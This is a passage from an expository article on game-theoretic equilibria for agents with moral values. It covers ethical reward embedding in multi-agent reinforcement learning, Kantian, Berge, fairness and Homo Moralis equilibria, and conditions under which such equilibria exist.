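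All these experiments use a single value that the designer has chosen for every agent. The requirement of equal treatment excludes a game in which A's moral value is honesty and B's is beneficence. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, extends the approach to several moral values, but only for one learning agent. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues leave multi-agent systems with several values to future work. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends giving each virtue its own reward and keeping these rewards separate.

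The designer also has to turn the value into rewards. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and assume it is already solved. They acknowledge that their process would teach agents to follow a mistaken or malicious specification just as effectively, and recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real application. Separating the two problems is reasonable, but it means the theorem guarantees that agents obey the ethical reward even if that reward is morally wrong.

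They also claim that the scale of the ethical rewards does not matter, so that a reward of 2.34 for donating would lead to the same equilibria as 0.7. This contradicts the rules of their game. An agent with exactly 10 apples can take another from the box, for a penalty of 1, and donate it on the next step. Agents discount rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, so the ethical value of taking and donating the apple is −1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.44. With a reward of 2.34, it would be about +0.87. Even after subtracting the private loss from donating, an agent would then gain by repeatedly taking apples out and putting them back if the weight on ethical rewards were above about 0.92.

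The theorem about scale assumes that a single strategy can be best on both penalties and praiseworthy actions. No strategy in this game is best on both, because an agent can always donate more by first taking apples it should leave alone, so the 2023 theorem doesn't strictly cover this game either. The experiments still work because the algorithm adds the two parts of the ethical reward and the penalty is larger than the reward for donating.

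Other researchers try to avoid writing the rewards by hand. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system by Chaput in which judging agents use argumentation to assess actions against moral values, while a companion system asks users how to handle dilemmas. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines what each value means through preferences over courses of behaviour, then represents those preferences with a vector of rewards. These approaches could supply the ethical reward that the embedding process takes as given, though someone still has to decide whose judgments to use.

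### One ethical equilibrium or all of them

A designed environment may have several Nash equilibria, so even if one is guaranteed to be ethical, agents may learn another. In the 2022 paper with the garbage example, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues claimed a stronger version of the theorem, in which raising the weight slightly above the threshold leaves only best-ethically-dominant equilibria. The 2023 theorem guarantees only that the target equilibrium is dominant.

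A weaker form of the earlier claim follows from dominance. If the reference policy is dominant at some weight, an unethical strategy does no better than it at that weight and earns less ethical reward, so any increase in the weight makes the unethical strategy strictly worse. Every Nash equilibrium at the higher weight therefore consists of ethical strategies. Each agent chooses the ethical strategy with the highest individual reward, so these equilibria are all best-ethical. In the example game, mutual defection is an equilibrium at a weight of 3 but not at 3.01.

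The objection is stronger when the reference policy is a Nash equilibrium but not dominant. If the payoff for mutual defection is 5 and the weight is 4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues would still count this as an ethical environment, because their definition requires only that at least one Nash equilibrium be best-ethical. In practice, they address this by training agents at the chosen weight and seeing what they learn. They used one algorithm to search for the weight and another to test the finished environment, which gives some evidence that the result does not depend on a particular learner. However, both algorithms are versions of PPO, and the stated aim is an environment that works for agents with any learning algorithm.

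## The view that the test for a stable choice should change

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues bring about cooperation by adding a reward for it, but each agent still applies Nash's test of whether it would gain by changing its strategy alone. Other theorists keep the payoffs of 6, 0, 9 and 3 and change how the agents choose. In some of these proposals, A and B can want only wealth and still avoid mutual defection, because they reason differently about how to get it.

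### If everyone did the same

Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. Roemer turns this into a rule for players of games. His Kantian player asks, in the words of Roemer (2018), "What is the single strategy I would most like all of us to play?" Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, calls the answer a simple Kantian equilibrium. It is a strategy *s*\* for which

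*u*ᵢ(*s*\*, …, *s*\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*, …, *s*) for every agent *i* and every strategy *s*.

If A and B both cooperate with probability *p* in the example game, each expects 3 + 6*p* − 3*p* = 3 + 3*p*. This is highest at *p* = 1, so mutual cooperation is the only simple Kantian equilibrium. Neither agent needs to care about the other. A wants both to cooperate because A then gets 6 instead of 3.

Kantian players do not always cooperate fully. If a lone defector got 15 and both agents cooperated with probability *p*, each would expect 3 + 9*p* − 6*p*², which peaks at 6.375 when *p* = 3/4. Both would then defect with probability 1/4, because a lone defector gains more than the lone cooperator loses. Roemer proves that the simple Kantian equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma is always Pareto optimal in expected payoffs, but he grants that it may fall short of people's intuitive idea of ideal cooperation.

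The test suits values such as doing one's share, where everyone's share is alike, but it works badly when people should do different things. In a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter, any of 20 people can win a prize by sending in their name, but only if nobody else does. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, shows that if everyone uses the same strategy, the best one is to send one's name with probability 1/20. Each person then has about a 1.9% chance of winning, whereas drawing lots to choose the sender would give everyone a 5% chance. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2019) likewise argue that Roemer's equilibrium explains cooperation well when each person's effort consistently helps or harms the others, but not when efficiency requires a division of labour. Istrate's remedy is to let agents adopt a common program that uses shared coin tosses to coordinate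 their actions.

Roemer also defines versions for agents whose actions differ. In a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, no agent would like everyone to multiply their actions by the same factor. In an additive one, no agent would like everyone to add the same amount. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) notes that the result then depends on the status quo and on the rule for changing actions.

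This dependence matters in the example game if the actions are probabilities of cooperating. Mutual defection is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, because both probabilities are zero and any multiple of zero is zero. It is also an equilibrium for A to cooperate half of the time and B to cooperate always, although A expects 7.5 and B only 3. The outcome in which only one player defects passes the additive test, because adding the same nonzero amount to both probabilities would push one of them below 0 or above 1. Grillo (2026) proposes a universalisation test that avoids such results by guaranteeing an outcome that Pareto-dominates the Nash equilibrium.

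### What is best for the others

The French mathematician Claude Berge suggested a test that reverses Nash's. A set of strategies is a Berge equilibrium if, for each agent, the others could not do more for that agent by changing their strategies, separately or together:

*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ) for every agent *i* and every alternative *s*₋ᵢ.

In the example game, B's expected payoff is 3 + 6*p* − 3*q*, and A controls *p*. Whatever B does, A maximizes B's expected payoff by always cooperating, and B can do the same for A. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only Berge equilibrium, as *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) proves for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

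*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) calls this behaviour "strategic altruism" to distinguish it from altruism in an agent's preferences. An altruist who adds a share of B's wealth to its own still counts the cost to itself, but an agent who follows Berge's test does not. Suppose the game were reversed, so that an agent gained 6 by cooperating and cost the other 3. Mutual cooperation would still give each agent 6 and mutual defection 3, but a lone cooperator would get 9 and a lone defector 0. Two Berge agents would both defect and get 3 each, although they would each have got 6 if both had looked after themselves. An altruist who gave both agents' wealth equal weight would cooperate.

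Pykacz, Bytner and Frackiewicz (2018), in *Example of a finite game with no Berge equilibria at all*, write that Berge equilibria generally give higher payoffs than Nash equilibria. They also write that, with two players, a Berge equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the payoffs exchanged. The reversed game is an exception to the general pattern because exchanging its payoffs gives back the Prisoner's Dilemma.

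Berge's test takes beneficence to an extreme and gives no weight to equality. If B defects, A would rather give B 9 and keep nothing than have 3 each. With three or more agents, two of them may also need a third to choose different strategies. Pykacz and colleagues use such a conflict to construct a game with no Berge equilibrium.

### Part self-interest, part morality

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe an agent who is partly selfish and partly Kantian. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff for playing *x* against *y*, this agent maximises

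(1 − *k*)·*u*(*x*, *y*) + *k*·*u*(*x*, *x*),

where *k*, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. The second term is the payoff the agent would get if the other agent played the same strategy. An agent with *k* = 0 is purely selfish, and one with *k* = 1 is purely Kantian.

In the example game, A's utility is (1 − *k*)(3 + 6*q* − 3*p*) + *k*(3 + 3*p*). Moving from defection to cooperation changes it by 6*k* − 3, whatever B does, so cooperation is a best reply when *k* is at least 1/2 and the only best reply when *k* is above 1/2. The threshold is the same for the altruist who adds a share of B's wealth to its own.

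Formally, Alger and Weibull put the Kantian question into the utility function and keep Nash's test. In the example game, standard theory can represent their agent by changing A's payoffs to 6 for mutual cooperation, 9 − 6*k* for defecting alone, 6*k* for cooperating alone and 3 for mutual defection. This does not work in general. If a lone defector got 15, a fully Kantian agent would value cooperation at 6, defection at 3 and cooperating with probability 3/4 at 6.375. Under the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a gamble cannot be better than its best prize. Alger and Weibull (2012), in the working paper of *Homo Moralis*, note that their agent's preferences do not generally satisfy these axioms.

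The degree of morality, *k*, can represent moral concern that is weighed against self-interest. It can give morality strict priority only when *k* is 1, and even then it covers only duties of the form "do what would be best if we all did it".

### Answering kindness with kindness

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts from the observation that people help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. To judge whether someone is being kind, they have to consider what that person meant to do, so Rabin lets an agent's utility depend on its beliefs as well as on what happens.

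He measures A's kindness by comparing what A gives B with what A could have given, in view of what A believes B is doing:

kindness = (B's payoff − B's equitable payoff) / (B's highest possible payoff − B's lowest).

The equitable payoff is halfway between the most and the least that B could get from the Pareto optimal outcomes A can bring about. If B cooperates, A can give B 6 or 0, so the equitable payoff is 3, and A's kindness is 1/2 if it cooperates and −1/2 if it defects. If B defects, A can give B 9 or 3, so the equitable payoff is 6, and the two kindness values are the same.

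A then maximises

A's material payoff + (B's kindness, as A sees it) × (1 + A's own kindness).

In a fairness equilibrium, both agents maximise this utility and their beliefs are correct. With payoffs of 6, 0, 9 and 3, A's utility is 6 + ½ × 1½ = 6.75 if it cooperates with a willing cooperator and 9 + ½ × ½ = 9.25 if it defects, so mutual cooperation is not a fairness equilibrium. Kindness matters more when less is at stake. If all payoffs were a tenth as large, A's utility would be 1.35 from cooperating and 1.15 from defecting. Mutual cooperation is a fairness equilibrium when the payoffs are at most a sixth of their original size. Mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium at any size, because for an agent who expects unkind treatment, defecting both gives a higher payoff and satisfies the wish to retaliate.

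The agent that dislikes unequal wealth also cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, but unlike Rabin's agent, it does not care whether B had a choice. Suppose B is forced to cooperate and the payoffs are a tenth of their original size. Rabin's agent, playing as A, sees no kindness in B's forced cooperation, so it defects to get 0.9 instead of 0.6. It would cooperate if B had cooperated by choice, even though the possible results are the same. A score that depends only on the distribution of wealth cannot produce both choices.

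Rabin also argues that even payoffs assigned to actions cannot do this. Two people want to spend the evening together, but the first prefers opera and the second boxing. In one equilibrium, both go to the boxing match. If little is at stake, another equilibrium has the first going to the opera and the second to the boxing, each believing that the other is refusing to meet out of spite. The second person goes to the boxing in both cases, so the first faces the same options, but strictly prefers boxing in one case and opera in the other. Rabin cites a reply by Van Kolpin, who fits such games into conventional theory by treating the choice of beliefs as part of a strategy.

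A fairness equilibrium accounts for reciprocity and players' motives, which scores on outcomes leave out. It does not account for unconditional kindness, because Rabin deliberately excludes pure altruism from the model.

### Any rule for choosing

In Nash's definition, every agent maximises its payoff. A more general approach lets each agent choose by its own rule, which *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (2014) calls a selection function. This function takes a context, which gives the outcome of each action the agent could take, and returns the actions the agent considers good. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2015), by Hedges, Oliva, Shprits, Winschel and Zahn, generalises Nash equilibrium by requiring each agent's action to be one that its own selection function picks, given what the others do. If every agent's rule is to maximise its own payoff, this is the ordinary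 Nash equilibrium.

When B cooperates in the example game, A's context is "cooperating leads to (6, 6) and defecting leads to (9, 0)". A rule of maximising one's own wealth picks defection, and a rule of maximising equality picks cooperation. Another rule might be to keep a promise to cooperate unless doing so would leave one with nothing. This rule doesn't require assigning a number to the promise. If both agents follow it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria, but lone defection is not.

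Some rules cannot be restated as maximising a fixed payoff. For example, a modest agent might always choose the option that is second best for itself. If it is offered 6 or 9, it takes 6, but if it is offered 6, 9 or 12, it takes 9. No single ranking of the amounts fits both choices, because it would have to put 6 above 9 for the first and below 9 for the second.

Because any rule is allowed, some selection function will fit any behaviour, which is the same difficulty that Binmore's critics raised about payoffs. A context also leaves out information that other tests need. When B cooperates, A's context does not include what would happen if both defected, so A cannot use it to ask Roemer's question. It also does not show whether B could have done otherwise, which Rabin's agent needs to know. A modeller could write a rule that always picks cooperation, but the rule would omit the reason for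 cooperating.

### The lone defector

At the Kantian and Berge equilibria of the example game, either agent can raise its wealth from 6 to 9 by defecting, which leaves the other with 0. The objection that agents can gain by defecting is most serious for Roemer, because his players want wealth and would prefer 9 to 6. A Kantian player chooses as if its own decision also determined the other player's. Istrate reports that the economist Robert Frank calls this "voodoo causation" and that the social theorist Jon Elster traces it to "magical thinking".

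Roemer replies that taking everyone else's behaviour as given is one way to pursue one's interests, and that people who are "in the same boat" can reasonably pursue theirs in another way. Two hunters who can catch a deer only together will cooperate because each wants to eat, even if neither cares whether the other eats. He does not believe that large-scale cooperation could survive if everyone reasoned like a Nash player.

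Roemer's evidence includes a trust game, in which the first player can give money to a second, the experimenter multiplies the gift, and the second player decides how much to return. Before they know their roles, two risk-averse Kantians would want the first player to give everything and the second to split the total evenly. In 34 games played by students, 11 first players gave everything, but only three of their partners returned an even share, and the other eight kept more than half. Roemer concludes that he cannot reject the hypothesis that a significant number of people are Kantian. The second players' choices are the better test of this, since a selfish first player who expected a generous return would also give everything.

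Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found that 28% of people cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while everyone chose the dominant strategy when the same payoffs came from a task that involved no other person. The cooperators were therefore probably not confused about the payoffs. But they need not have been reasoning as Kantians, because altruists and Rabin's reciprocators would also treat the two tasks differently.

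Describing how people reason does not show that they reason well. Hofstadter offers a justification, which he calls superrationality. He argues that if reason dictates an answer to a problem, everyone in the same position will reach it, so the only possible outcomes are those in which everyone makes the same choice. This is convincing for two copies of one program that receive the same information, but for two strangers it depends on how confident each is that the other reasons the same way.

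A Kantian may be able to protect itself without that confidence. According to *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026), whether Kantians can compete with Nash players depends on the reference point from which they imagine the common change. In the example game, if B always defects and A cooperates with probability *p*, multiplying both probabilities by *r* gives A a payoff of 3 − 3*pr*. This is highest when *r* is 0, so A defects too, whereas a simple Kantian would keep cooperating and get nothing.

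### Why evolution might favour morality

Alger and Weibull answer the objection by asking which preferences would survive if material payoffs determined how fast each type of agent spread. Agents meet in pairs and do not know each other's type. The answer depends on the index of assortativity, σ, which is the probability that an agent of a very rare type meets another agent of the same type. It is 0 if agents meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type.

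Suppose the residents of a population all play *y* and a few newcomers play *x*. A newcomer meets its own type with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so its average material payoff is

(1 − σ)·*u*(*x*, *y*) + σ·*u*(*x*, *x*).

This is the utility function of Alger and Weibull's moral agent with *k* = σ. Residents with that degree of morality already play the strategy that would be best for a newcomer, so a newcomer who plays anything else does worse. The theorem requires the best reply to be unique, and it establishes stability only against types that would behave differently from the residents.

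With σ = 0.6 in the example game, cooperative residents get 6, while a rare defector averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.4, so defection declines. With σ = 0.25, the defector averages 7.5 and defection spreads. Evolution therefore supports cooperation here only if a rare agent meets its own type more than half the time. Alger and Weibull argue that some assortment is common because people interact with relatives, neighbours and those who share their culture or religion. But *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that when matching is random, the same theorem predicts *k* = 0, which is plain self-interest.

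Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lets agents choose their partners and finds that, in every stable outcome, agents match only with others who carry the same label. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* finds that Kantians do better than Nash players if they can tell whom they are facing, but that selection otherwise favours Nash players. In each case, cooperators are protected because they are less likely to meet defectors or can identify them more easily.

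Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, dispute the claim that evolution favours morality over ordinary altruism. They show that the definition of stability has a loophole, because it counts a type as stable when the model has no equilibrium. When they close the loophole by allowing mixed strategies or different roles, either altruists win wherever the two types behave differently, or the differences almost disappear because every equilibrium between moral agents is also an equilibrium between altruists.

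The second possibility occurs, for example, when a lone defector's payoff is 15. Two moral agents with *k* = 1/2 are then in equilibrium when each cooperates with probability 1/3, and so are two altruists who give the other's wealth a weight of 1/2. Each agent averages about 5.3 in this equilibrium. The altruists also have equilibria in which one cooperates and the other defects, and they average 7.5 if they take turns in these roles. The evolutionary argument therefore supports some concern beyond self-interest under assortative matching, but it does not show that this concern must be Kantian.

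### Applying the tests to equality

Roemer, Berge, and Alger and Weibull apply their tests to ordinary payoffs, but the same tests can apply to a score for another value, such as equality. When equality was the score in a single round of the example game, Nash's test gave three equilibria: both agents cooperate, both defect, or each cooperates with probability 1/2.

Berge's test gives the same three, because the agents share a score and each helps the other exactly when it helps itself. Under Roemer's test, both agents use the same probability *p*, so the expected score of (1 − 2*p*)(1 − 2*q*) becomes (1 − 2*p*)², which is highest at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. This removes the random pair but leaves two equally good answers. Istrate warns that Kantian players who cannot communicate may choose different ones. If A cooperates and B defects, the equality score is −1, the lowest possible.

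A mixture of the two ways of reasoning avoids both problems. With a degree of morality *k* between 0 and 1, A maximises

(1 − *k*)(1 − 2*p*)(1 − 2*q*) + *k*(1 − 2*p*)².

If B chooses at random, the first term is 0 whatever A does, and the second term makes A prefer either pure action to a mixture. Both agents choosing at random is therefore no longer an equilibrium, however small *k* is. Nor is one agent defecting alone, because the first term still gives each agent a reason to match the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both remain equilibria.

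## Whether an equilibrium over values exists

The example game has had at least one equilibrium under every definition so far, but other games or values may have none. Without an equilibrium, at least one agent has a reason to change its strategy, whatever the group is doing.

### What Nash's theorem needs

Nash's theorem covers games with finitely many agents, each of which has finitely many pure strategies (strategies that leave nothing to chance) and may mix them. A common proof looks for a set of strategies that is a best reply to itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem says that one exists under three conditions:

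1. The agents' possible strategies form a closed and bounded set that contains every blend of its members. The mixtures of finitely many pure strategies form such a set.
2. Every agent always has a best reply, and any blend of two best replies is also a best reply.
3. Best replies do not jump. If B's strategy moves gradually towards some limit, and A's best replies move towards a limit too, A's limit is a best reply to B's.

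Expected payoffs meet the second condition because they are linear in an agent's own mixture. If A tosses a fair coin to choose between two pure strategies, its expected payoff is the average of their expected payoffs.

An equilibrium may require mixed strategies. Suppose the agents play one round of the example game, A values equality, and B values hierarchy, meaning that B prefers unequal holdings regardless of who has more. A's expected score is (1 − 2*p*)(1 − 2*q*), and B's is the negative of that. B gains by switching when their choices match, and A gains by switching when they differ, so the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate with probability 1/2. The game has the same structure as matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ.

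### Alignment equilibria when agents may use any plan

Montes and Sierra left open the question of when an alignment equilibrium exists. Nash's theorem provides an answer for games with finitely many rounds and actions, by an argument original to this reference.

A plan for ten rounds of the example game specifies an agent's move after every sequence of moves the other agent might have made. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such sequences, so each agent has a finite number of plans, 2¹⁰²³. Each pair of plans, one per agent, produces exactly one path, which has a fixed score for each agent. If the agents mix their plans, an agent's expected alignment is the average of its scores, weighted by the probability of each pair, so it is linear in each agent's own mixture. With these scores as payoffs, Nash's theorem guarantees at least one alignment equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.

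The argument holds even if the agents have different values, and the formula for a value can be anything that gives each path a number, such as one that compares successive states or gives later rounds less weight. The argument also holds under any norms that leave every agent at least one action in every situation. An endless game has infinitely many plans, so the argument does not cover it.

### Fixed cooperation probabilities

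In Montes and Sierra's first family of strategies, each agent chooses one probability of cooperating and uses it in every round. This is the same as a mixed strategy only when the game lasts one round, though they call the two analogous. In a longer game, an agent playing a mixed strategy could toss one coin at the start to decide between always cooperating and always defecting, and no fixed probability of cooperating in each round reproduces that behaviour.

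The difference matters for equality, because its score depends on accumulated wealth and so is not linear in the agent's probability of cooperating. The expected score for personal gain is linear, since personal gain depends on one round at a time. Suppose the game lasts two rounds and B cooperates with probability 1/2. A's expected equality score is −0.05 if it never cooperates and 0.04 if it always does. If A cooperates with probability 1/2, the score is 0.12, well above the midpoint of the other two. When an agent varies its moves, unequal rounds can cancel out, as when each agent defects alone once and both end up with 9.

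If a value gives all agents the same score, an equilibrium still exists. The score changes continuously with the two probabilities, so it reaches a maximum at some pair, and neither agent can raise it further alone. An equilibrium also exists if A seeks gain, because A always defects and B has a best reply to that.

When agents hold conflicting values, there may be no equilibrium. In the two-round game, suppose again that A values equality and B values hierarchy. Whatever A's probability of cooperating, B does best by either always or never cooperating. A's best reply is to copy B, but B then does best to switch to the opposite extreme. If both cooperate with probability 1/2, which was the equilibrium for a single round, B can raise its score from −0.12 to 0.05 by never cooperating. There is also no equilibrium when the score is the limit that Montes and Sierra's equality formula approaches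 in an endless game. The two-round game does have an equilibrium if the agents may randomize over all their plans.

Lin and colleagues faced a similar problem in games with many steps, where an agent's expected scores are not linear in the probabilities it uses at each step. They instead describe a strategy by its occupancy measure, which is how often the agent is expected to be in each state and take each action there. The expected scores are linear in these frequencies. The method requires that the agent can use different probabilities in different states, so it does not help an agent that must use the same probabilities in every state.

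### Several values and incomplete preferences

A Pareto equilibrium exists in every finite game if the agents compare vectors of expected scores. Giving every value any positive weight and adding up each agent's weighted scores produces a game with ordinary payoffs, which has a Nash equilibrium. By Shapley's theorem, that equilibrium is also a Pareto equilibrium of the original game.

The weights must be positive. If both agents put all their weight on equality and none on gain, cooperating with probability 1/2 is a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game. It is not a Pareto equilibrium, because either agent can switch to defection, which raises its gain and leaves expected equality unchanged.

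Dominance is only one kind of incomplete preference. Shafer and Sonnenschein (1975), in *Equilibrium in Abstract Economies without Ordered Preferences*, prove a more general result that requires neither completeness nor transitivity. Each agent's strategies must form a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set, and its preferences must meet two conditions:

- If an agent prefers another strategy to its present one, it still does after any sufficiently small change in that strategy or in what anyone is doing.
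- An agent's present strategy is never a blend of strategies that it prefers to it.

The theorem also holds when an agent's available strategies depend on what the others do, provided that the set of these strategies varies continuously and is always nonempty, closed and convex.

Jack, who prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, can meet both conditions. Suppose he compares two lotteries by imagining one draw from each and favoring the lottery whose prize he is more likely to prefer. No lottery beats one that gives him *x*, *y* and *z* with equal probability, so he has a stable choice despite his cyclic preferences. *Nash equilibria of games when players’ preferences are quasi‐transitive* covers a milder departure from the standard axioms, in which indifference need not be transitive, and identifies axioms sufficient for an equilibrium.

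Dominance does not meet the first condition. In the example game, if B cooperates with probability 1/2, A's vector from defecting dominates its vector from cooperating. If that probability rises even slightly, defecting lowers equality and no longer dominates. Shafer and Sonnenschein's theorem therefore guarantees only a weak equilibrium point, at which no agent can improve on all its values at once. The argument from positive weights is needed to show that there is an equilibrium at which no agent can move to a dominating vector.

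### The (Im)balancing act game

When agents have utility functions over several values, whether Nash's theorem applies depends on the order of calculation. If they apply the functions before averaging, each outcome gives each agent a single number. Rădulescu and colleagues note that this is an ordinary finite game with at least one equilibrium. If they average first, an equilibrium may not exist, as Rădulescu and colleagues prove with the (Im)balancing act game, in which both agents receive the same vector.

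| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: middle | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: left | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Agent 1: middle | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Agent 1: right | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Agent 1's utility is *v*₁² + *v*₂², which favours a lopsided vector. Agent 2's utility is *v*₁ × *v*₂, which favours a balanced one.

To see why there is no equilibrium, number the actions 0, 1 and 2 from left to right. The second component of the vector is then the sum of the two agents' numbers, and the first is 4 minus that sum. Let *x* be the average of Agent 1's number and *y* the average of Agent 2's. The average vector is

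(4 − *x* − *y*, *x* + *y*).

Agent 2 can always get its highest possible utility by choosing *y* = 2 − *x*, which makes the average (2, 2). Any equilibrium must therefore have this average, which gives Agent 1 a utility of 8. But Agent 1 can always get at least 10 by playing left if *y* is at most 1 and right if *y* is at least 1. One of the two agents can always do better by changing its strategy, so no equilibrium exists.

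If the agents apply their utility functions before averaging the payoffs, the game has an equilibrium in which Agent 2 always plays middle and Agent 1 plays left or right with equal probability. Each play gives (3, 1) or (1, 3), and either is worth 10 to Agent 1 and 3 to Agent 2. If the averaging comes first, the same strategies give (2, 2) and are not an equilibrium, because Agent 1 would rather play left every time.

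Ropke and colleagues prove that an equilibrium still exists when agents average their payoff vectors before applying their utility functions, if every utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. A function is quasiconcave if a blend of two vectors is never worth less than the worse of the two. Agent 2's function is quasiconcave for vectors without negative numbers, so two agents with that function would have an equilibrium in a game with such payoffs. Agent 1's function is not quasiconcave, because (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 16 but their blend (2, 2) is worth only 8. In another of their games, both agents have Agent 1's function, and again no equilibrium exists. The game resembles matching pennies, which has an equilibrium only if the players are willing to mix, but each of these agents loses utility by mixing.

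The proof treats every mixed strategy as a pure strategy in a larger game with infinitely many options. The same approach covers games whose paths can differ in length, which the earlier argument for alignment equilibria left out. For these games, Montes and Sierra's general formula divides the total preference by the total number of transitions. The expected values of both totals are linear in an agent's mixed strategy. Their ratio is quasiconcave, though not linear, so an alignment equilibrium still exists.

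Continuity and quasiconcavity are sufficient but not necessary conditions for an equilibrium. For example, the agents described earlier that want wealth but get no utility if average equality is below 0 have discontinuous utility functions. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the example game for two such agents when they average first.

A game with no Nash equilibrium can still have a correlated equilibrium, in which a device recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. In the (Im)balancing act game, Rădulescu and colleagues let the device always recommend middle to Agent 2, and recommend left to Agent 1 with probability 3/4 and right with probability 1/4. Agent 1 gets a value of 10 from following either recommendation, and Agent 2 gets an average payoff of (2.5, 1.5), which it values at 3.75. Neither can do better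 by deviating, provided each averages its payoffs after receiving a recommendation. If Agent 1 instead averages over all the recommendations it might receive, it again prefers to play left every time.

### Strict priority

An agent that gives one value strict priority over another can also leave a game without an equilibrium. In *On the Foundations of Game Theory*, Fishburn disputes the belief, which he calls folklore, that such preferences cause no difficulty for game theory. One of his counterexamples is matching pennies with a second value, on which the player who wants to match gets a bonus for choosing a particular side.

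The example game has the same structure if A ranks equality first and gain second, and B ranks hierarchy first. The table gives A's scores for equality, then gain.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1/3 | −1, −1 |
| A defects | −1, 1 | 1, −1/3 |

Defecting always gives A 2/3 more gain, but A considers gain only when equality is tied. A therefore cooperates if B's probability of cooperating is above 1/2 and defects if it is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, A's choice does not affect expected equality, so A defects for the extra gain. A never has a reason to mix. No pair of strategies is stable, because if A always cooperates, B defects and A then wants to defect too, and if A always defects, B cooperates and A then wants to cooperate.

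Nash's theorem does not apply because A's best reply is to cooperate as B's probability falls towards 1/2, but not at 1/2 itself. With ordinary payoffs, both actions would be best replies at the point where A switches between them.

A small weight on gain restores the equilibrium. If A maximises its equality score plus ε times its gain score, for some ε between 0 and 3, the equilibrium is

*p* = 1/2 and *q* = 1/2 + ε/6.

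As ε shrinks, this pair approaches (1/2, 1/2), which is not an equilibrium under strict priority. In *Evolutionary Stability with Lexicographic Preferences*, Swinkels and Samuelson (2003) call such a point a limit Nash equilibrium, because it is the limit of equilibria in nearby games with continuous preferences. Every Nash equilibrium of a game with strict priorities is also a limit Nash equilibrium, but the converse is false.

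*Non-Archimedean Zero-Sum Games* (Cococcioni, Fiaschi and Lambertini, 2021) instead proposes a way to solve two-player zero-sum games whose payoffs can be infinite or infinitesimal. An infinitesimal ε gives equality strict priority over gain. The formula above then still describes an equilibrium, provided that B may use a probability infinitesimally greater than 1/2.

Strict priorities do not always remove the equilibrium. If A and B both put equality first and gain second, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. But even when equilibria exist, the usual ways of choosing among them may fail. Quesada (2003), in *Negative results in the theory of games with lexicographic utilities*, finds games that have equilibria but no perfect equilibrium, meaning one that can withstand small mistakes.

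### When a best-ethical equilibrium exists

A best-ethical equilibrium gives ethical reward strict priority over individual reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method for finding one assumes that each agent has a best policy that does not depend on what the others do. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues write that this assumption is "hardly true" in larger and more realistic environments.

For existence alone, it is enough to make the weaker assumption that each agent's set of most ethical strategies stays the same whatever the others do. The following argument is this reference's own. If each agent has finitely many pure strategies and a single ethical score, then removing every pure strategy that is not among the agent's most ethical leaves a finite game with individual rewards as payoffs. This game has a Nash equilibrium. At that equilibrium, no agent can behave more ethically, and none can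 earn more individual reward by switching to another ethical strategy, so it is a best-ethical equilibrium.

As before, an ethical reward for cooperating meets this assumption, but one based on equality of wealth does not. Games with many states can also violate it, even if the ethical reward depends only on the current state and the agent's own action, because other agents can change the state. For example, in the Ethical Gathering Game, an agent's donation earns no ethical reward if another agent has just filled the box.

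Without the assumption, a large ethical weight may not be able to replace strict priority. In the game between equality and hierarchy, a small ε is equivalent to a large weight on equality. However large the weight, A cooperates half the time in the weighted game's equilibrium, although it could raise the equality score by ε/3 by always cooperating. A single agent's ethical losses have a minimum size, as explained earlier, but when B mixes its actions, A's ethical loss depends on B's probabilities and has no such minimum.

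### The definitions compared

A simple Kantian equilibrium, which is based on universalising, exists in any finite symmetric game because all the agents maximise the same continuous function. A counterexample by Pykacz and colleagues shows that a Berge equilibrium, which is based on helping others, does not always exist.

| Definition | Condition | Does an equilibrium exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium on payoffs | Finite game, mixing allowed | Always |
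| Alignment equilibrium, any plan | Finitely many rounds and actions, mixing allowed | Always |
| Alignment equilibrium, fixed probabilities | Everyone has the same continuous score | Always |
| Alignment equilibrium, fixed probabilities | Scores conflict | Not always |
| Pareto equilibrium on expected scores | Finite game, mixing allowed | Always |
| Utility applied before averaging | Finite game, mixing allowed | Always |
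| Utility applied after averaging | Finite game, continuous and quasiconcave utility | Always |
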